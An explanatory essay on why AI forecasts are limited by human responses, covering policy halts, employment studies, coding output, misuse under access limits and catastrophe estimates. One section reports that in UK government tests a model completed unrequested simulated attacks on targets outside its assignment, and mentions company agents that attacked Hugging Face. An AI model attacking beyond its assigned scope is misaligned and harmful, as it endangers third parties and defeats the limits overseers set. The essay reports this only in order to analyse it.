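A long halt delays AI by its full length only if all the leading countries take part. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so will probably require an agreement with China. His group's proposal for 2040 is a verified slowdown by the major powers in which companies keep working, slowly and in the open. If governments adopted it, forecasts of full automation within a few years would become irrelevant, even if they had been right about what was technically possible.

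Such an agreement faces serious obstacles. Amodei opposes a halt, and President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI. But the Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and do Rosario expects renewed efforts to pass safety rules. The United States and China have also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though this falls far short of limiting research. A coordinated halt within a year therefore looks unlikely, but one remains possible in the 2030s, especially if a serious accident changes people's minds.

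Limits like those Pachocki proposes would make the chance of an intervention depend on the capability being forecast. A constant hazard rate assumes that a halt is equally likely each year, but his limits would apply once AI reached a certain capability, so faster progress would trigger them sooner. A forecaster could correctly predict every capability below the limit and still not know when companies would pass it, because that would depend on advances in monitoring AI.

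For forecasts of up to about a year, the pauses seen so far matter less than uncertainty about how fast AI is improving now. For forecasts of the next two or three years, Lifland's two-month delay is also small compared with the 24-month gap between the fastest and slowest uplift estimates. Over that period, a chip shortage or a new training method could easily shift the date of a milestone by more than a waiting period would. Interventions matter more for forecasts for 2035, because a treaty could delay a milestone by many years and the technical trend gives no information about whether governments will sign one. Halstead's 80% probability of an automated coder by 2035 applies only if more than eight years pass without anyone slowing AI down.

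## How far does this limit forecasts of AI's effects on society?

An AI model that can do a job doesn't by itself change how many people hold that job. An employer has to buy the model and reorganise work around it, the law has to allow this, and customers may buy more if prices fall. Someone who wants to misuse the model needs access to it and an undefended target. People can change any of these steps in response to the technology or to forecasts about it.

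A forecast of AI's effects has the uncertainty of a capability forecast, plus uncertainty about how people will respond. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI can do most of a profession's tasks by 2030, a 50% chance that most employers will use it by then if it can, and a 40% chance that the profession shrinks by a quarter if they do. The chance of that decline by this route is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18. Certainty about the capability would raise this only to 0.20, so most of the uncertainty is about what employers and customers will do.

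### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, according to a physician's article in The New Republic.

The ten years are now over, and the profession is doing well. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from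 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. That projection also depends on conditions that a large advance in AI could change.

The economist Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about what software would be able to do, and it seems to have been wrong, at least for the job as a whole. The physician in The New Republic wrote eight years later that deep learning still couldn't do what a radiologist does. But even if the prediction had been right about reading scans, the advice could have been bad, because the need for radiologists also depended on how many scans doctors would order. Radiologists told CNN that demand for imaging and an ageing population are probably driving the need for their work. If software cut the time radiologists spend on each scan by 30%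 while the number of scans rose by 50%, hospitals would need 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as many radiologists.

Cheaper work can itself create more demand. Suppose AI lets each worker produce *A* times as much and prices fall in proportion. Let *η* be the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales are then multiplied by *A*^*η*, and the number of workers needed to produce them by

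*A*^(*η* − 1)

If *A* is 1.5, employment falls by 18% when *η* is 0.5 and rises by 22% when *η* is 1.5. The AI system is equally capable in both cases, so a forecaster who knew exactly how capable it would be still couldn't say whether employment would rise or fall.

Hinton's forecast may also have affected the supply of radiologists. The physician in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. This is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. If enough students avoid a specialty because they expect it to disappear, and demand does not fall, hospitals will be short of specialists and have to pay more for them.

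### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI affects employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US firms. It follows the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and divides them into fifths.

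Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as it did in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment still rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

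Firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people, since young workers left AI-exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. Their employment fell mostly in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. They also used a sample of firms going back to 2018 to compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, allowing for other differences between them. The ranges below are based on their standard errors.

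| Differences between occupations allowed for | Shortfall for ages 22–25, in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Working from home | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 | −1 to 20 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Controlling for education halves the estimate, and the range then includes zero. This could mean that something else has hurt young graduates, or that AI has affected them most because it is good at what people learn from textbooks. The exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Responding to an earlier version of the study, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that blaming AI was a flawed diagnosis. Evidence for an AI effect is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that it is largest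 where people use AI to replace tasks.

The 19% figure also doesn't mean that young people lost 19% of their jobs. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and five move from the exposed group to the other. The exposed group then employs 95 and the other 105, a gap of almost 10%, although nobody is out of work. In the ADP sample, less exposed occupations made up for much of the decline in exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

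The AI employment gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. At the same pace it would reach about 36% by the middle of 2030, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't predict that it will. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say they don't know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. They write that AI's future effects will depend on technical progress, how fast firms and workers adopt it, policy, how firms and workers adjust, and the wider economy.

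The 36% figure holds only if all those conditions keep producing the same yearly change, and some seem unlikely to. Firms that stop training beginners may later run short of experienced staff and start hiring again, or the government may subsidise first jobs. But reactions could also widen the gap. If students avoid programming because they have read that AI will take the jobs, employment of young programmers may fall even at firms that still want to hire them.

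### Unemployment among new graduates

Unemployment figures are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer enrolled in education. They looked at June, July and August, when new graduates are looking for work and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers to avoid mistaking this seasonal rise for an effect of AI.

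Unemployment in this group was 7.3% in the summer of 2026, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), within the previous four summers' range of 6.3% (2022) to 7.8% (2024). It had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or among young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by almost two points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

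Some business leaders had expected worse. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, who worried that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years, even without a recession. They also cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said he had expected more displacement by now.

This result conflicts less with the payroll study than it seems to. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, employment in an exposed occupation falls without unemployment rising. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that such surveys lack the precision to follow small groups. Fairlie and Wu could therefore have missed a modest rise in unemployment. They warn that later classes may be affected more if firms keep using AI more intensively.

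Data from other countries are mixed. Statistics Canada compared the hiring rate of people aged 15 to 29 in the six months before November 2022 with the rate in the six months before August 2026. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace. If AI had been the main cause of weak youth hiring, we would expect the rate to fall more in the jobs that AI could more easily replace.

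In France, the insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs studied vacancies registered with the public employment service. Within the same sector, occupations with 10 percentage points more exposure to AI had 12.4% lower growth in vacancies between the third quarters of 2022 and 2026, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). The shortfall was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for entry-level jobs, whereas the American payroll data showed a gap only for young workers. Employers can stop advertising senior posts without dismissing the people who hold them, so a change may appear in vacancies before it appears in employment. But Coface does not claim to have isolated AI's contribution either.

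NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms. At the companies that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. Fast-growing companies may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs. But it is evidence against forecasts that assume every firm will use AI to employ fewer people.

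Workers can also change what they do without changing jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, Americans in occupations with high AI exposure and adoption have become less likely than others to find or switch jobs, but more likely to switch activities within a job. A forecast that simply subtracts the tasks AI can do from today's jobs misses these changes in activities. Overall, the evidence supports forecasts of a harder start for young people in some occupations better than it supports forecasts of mass unemployment, but it covers only the first few years of the technology.

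### More code, few more releases

Software is a good place to test whether AI capability leads to output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave public records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

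Researchers estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a recorded set of changes to the code, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes, and a release is a finished version for people to use.

| Stage of the work | Output after adoption, relative to before |
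|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A forecast of finished software based on lines of code would have been far off. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release, and they can't easily replace this work with more code. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

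A simplified, one-stage version shows how strong this limit is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort, both equal to 1 before AI, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

*Y* = (0.5*X*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. If *X* rises to 10, output is still only 1.26, and no amount of extra code can raise it much further. Once people are the bottleneck, even a correct forecast that AI will write ten times as much code is little help in predicting how much software companies will finish.

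But if companies also let AI review and release code, *H* rises to 2.8 as well, and so does output. A forecaster who had seen several improvements in coding make little difference to releases might then badly underestimate the effect of the next one. The relation between code and releases has little autonomy in Haavelmo's sense, because it depends on how companies organise their work, which managers can change. A forecast that assumes unchanged institutions can therefore be too low as well as too high.

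Releasing an app has little effect if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, although its size varied and one marketplace showed little change. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have made more difference.

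*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found an even larger gap between use and output. It trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions in the work of 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised the quarterly number of code contributions by only 3.6%. The two studies measure different things, since the earlier one estimates what happens to people who adopt the tools and this one starts from AI's share of all code. Both give reason not to treat AI's share of code as a measure of how much more software people produce.

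### Misuse when access is limited

Forecasts of misuse often start from what a model could help an attacker do. To estimate the actual harm, a forecaster also needs to know how many people would try, how many of them can use the model, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Developers control much of the access to models, and defenders can use AI too.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a serious cyberattack each year. Without AI, 5% succeed, and with an advanced model, 20% do. The table assumes that everyone who can use the model does.

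| Situation | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| No advanced model exists | 50 |
| Every attacker can use the model | 200 |
| Access limits stop nine in ten attackers from using it | 65 |
| The same limits, and defenders prevent half the remaining attacks | 33 |
| The limits end, and defenders still prevent half the attacks | 100 |

A forecast based only on capability gives 200 attacks. With access limits and good defences, there could be fewer attacks than before the model existed. The forecast also needs a date, as the last row shows, because access limits may last only until a competitor releases a similar model without them. What happens then depends on how much defenders did in the meantime.

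OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates this limit. OpenAI had classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI also planned to expand access and loosen some safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, so a forecast that assumed the September restrictions would stay in place was already likely to become outdated.

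There is little public evidence that the limits have changed outcomes. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use, switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

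This is good evidence that the model can do something worth restricting. But a test with the classifiers off can't show how well they work, and a test of what the model does unprompted is weak evidence of how much it would help a criminal. Limits on customers also don't restrain a company's own agents, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Counting refused requests also would not show how many attacks the limits prevent, since a person refused by one model may get help from another. A better test would be to give some security professionals the restricted version of Astra and others the full one, then compare how often they break into a simulated network. This would measure only the effect on people who use Astra. To estimate the effect on real attacks, researchers would also need to know what attackers use instead and how many weaknesses defenders have fixed because they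 had access first. Without this evidence, it seems reasonable to expect the limits to prevent some attacks, but not to say precisely how many.

### Catastrophe with and without a response

Estimates of catastrophic risk depend even more on what they assume about how people will respond. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance, from all causes over a hundred years, of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. He puts the chance from AI that doesn't share human goals at one in ten.

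Ord's estimates assume that people will make substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow. He wrote that the estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that people would carry on as they were, and compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected people to remove. This suggests a total risk of about one in three without the extra effort. Deutsch rejects such probabilities, but anyone who uses them needs to know whether they assume that effort.

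In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah estimated that there was very roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by acting against people, even without additional intervention by longtermists, people who prioritize humanity's long-run future.

Shah's 10% and Ord's one in ten rest on different assumptions, so the matching numbers don't show that they agree. Ord's figure includes extra efforts to reduce the risk, and Shah's leaves some of them out. If, for illustration, Shah thought work by longtermists would halve the risk, and Ord thought extra effort would halve the risk from AI as it does his total, their estimates would be 5% and 10% with those efforts, and 10% and 20% without them.

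| Estimate of the risk from AI | Without the extra effort | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Shah | 10% | 5% |
| Ord | 20% | 10% |

On either basis, Ord's estimate would be twice as high as Shah's. The two estimates seem to agree only when figures from different columns are compared. The comparison is rough because Ord also counted catastrophes that leave survivors, and he limited his estimate to a century.

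Shah's condition is also much narrower than "nobody does anything". One of his main reasons for optimism was that AI would develop gradually enough for researchers to notice problems and correct them. Without those corrections, the risk would presumably be higher than 10%, so his figure is too low to use as the risk when society makes no effort. It is also too high to use as his overall forecast if longtermists' work reduces the risk at all. He gave the figure three years before ChatGPT was released, so it shouldn't be taken as his present view.

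Quoting a conditional estimate as an overall one has the same effect as sleepwalk bias. If the risk of catastrophe is one in three without a response and one in six with the expected response, quoting one in three as the overall risk doubles it. This mistake can lead people to give up on careers or long-term plans because they think disaster is more likely than the forecaster does.

The opposite worry is that including the response in a forecast makes people complacent. If everyone reads that the risk is moderate because others will deal with it, fewer people may try to. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% with an adequate response and one in three without. If the chance of an adequate response is 59%, the overall risk is one in six. If publishing that figure reassures enough people to cut the chance of an adequate response to 30%, the risk rises to about one in four.

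This is a reasonable worry, but nobody knows how strongly people react this way, and an alarming figure could also discourage them by making the problem seem hopeless. The development pauses of 2026 showed that companies will sometimes act on a danger, but the pauses were short, which is a reason not to assume that the response will be adequate. Forecasters who include a response in the estimate should say how large a response they are assuming and who would have to make it. Otherwise, an official who reads only "one in six" can't tell whether the figure depends on a law that their own government hasn't yet passed.
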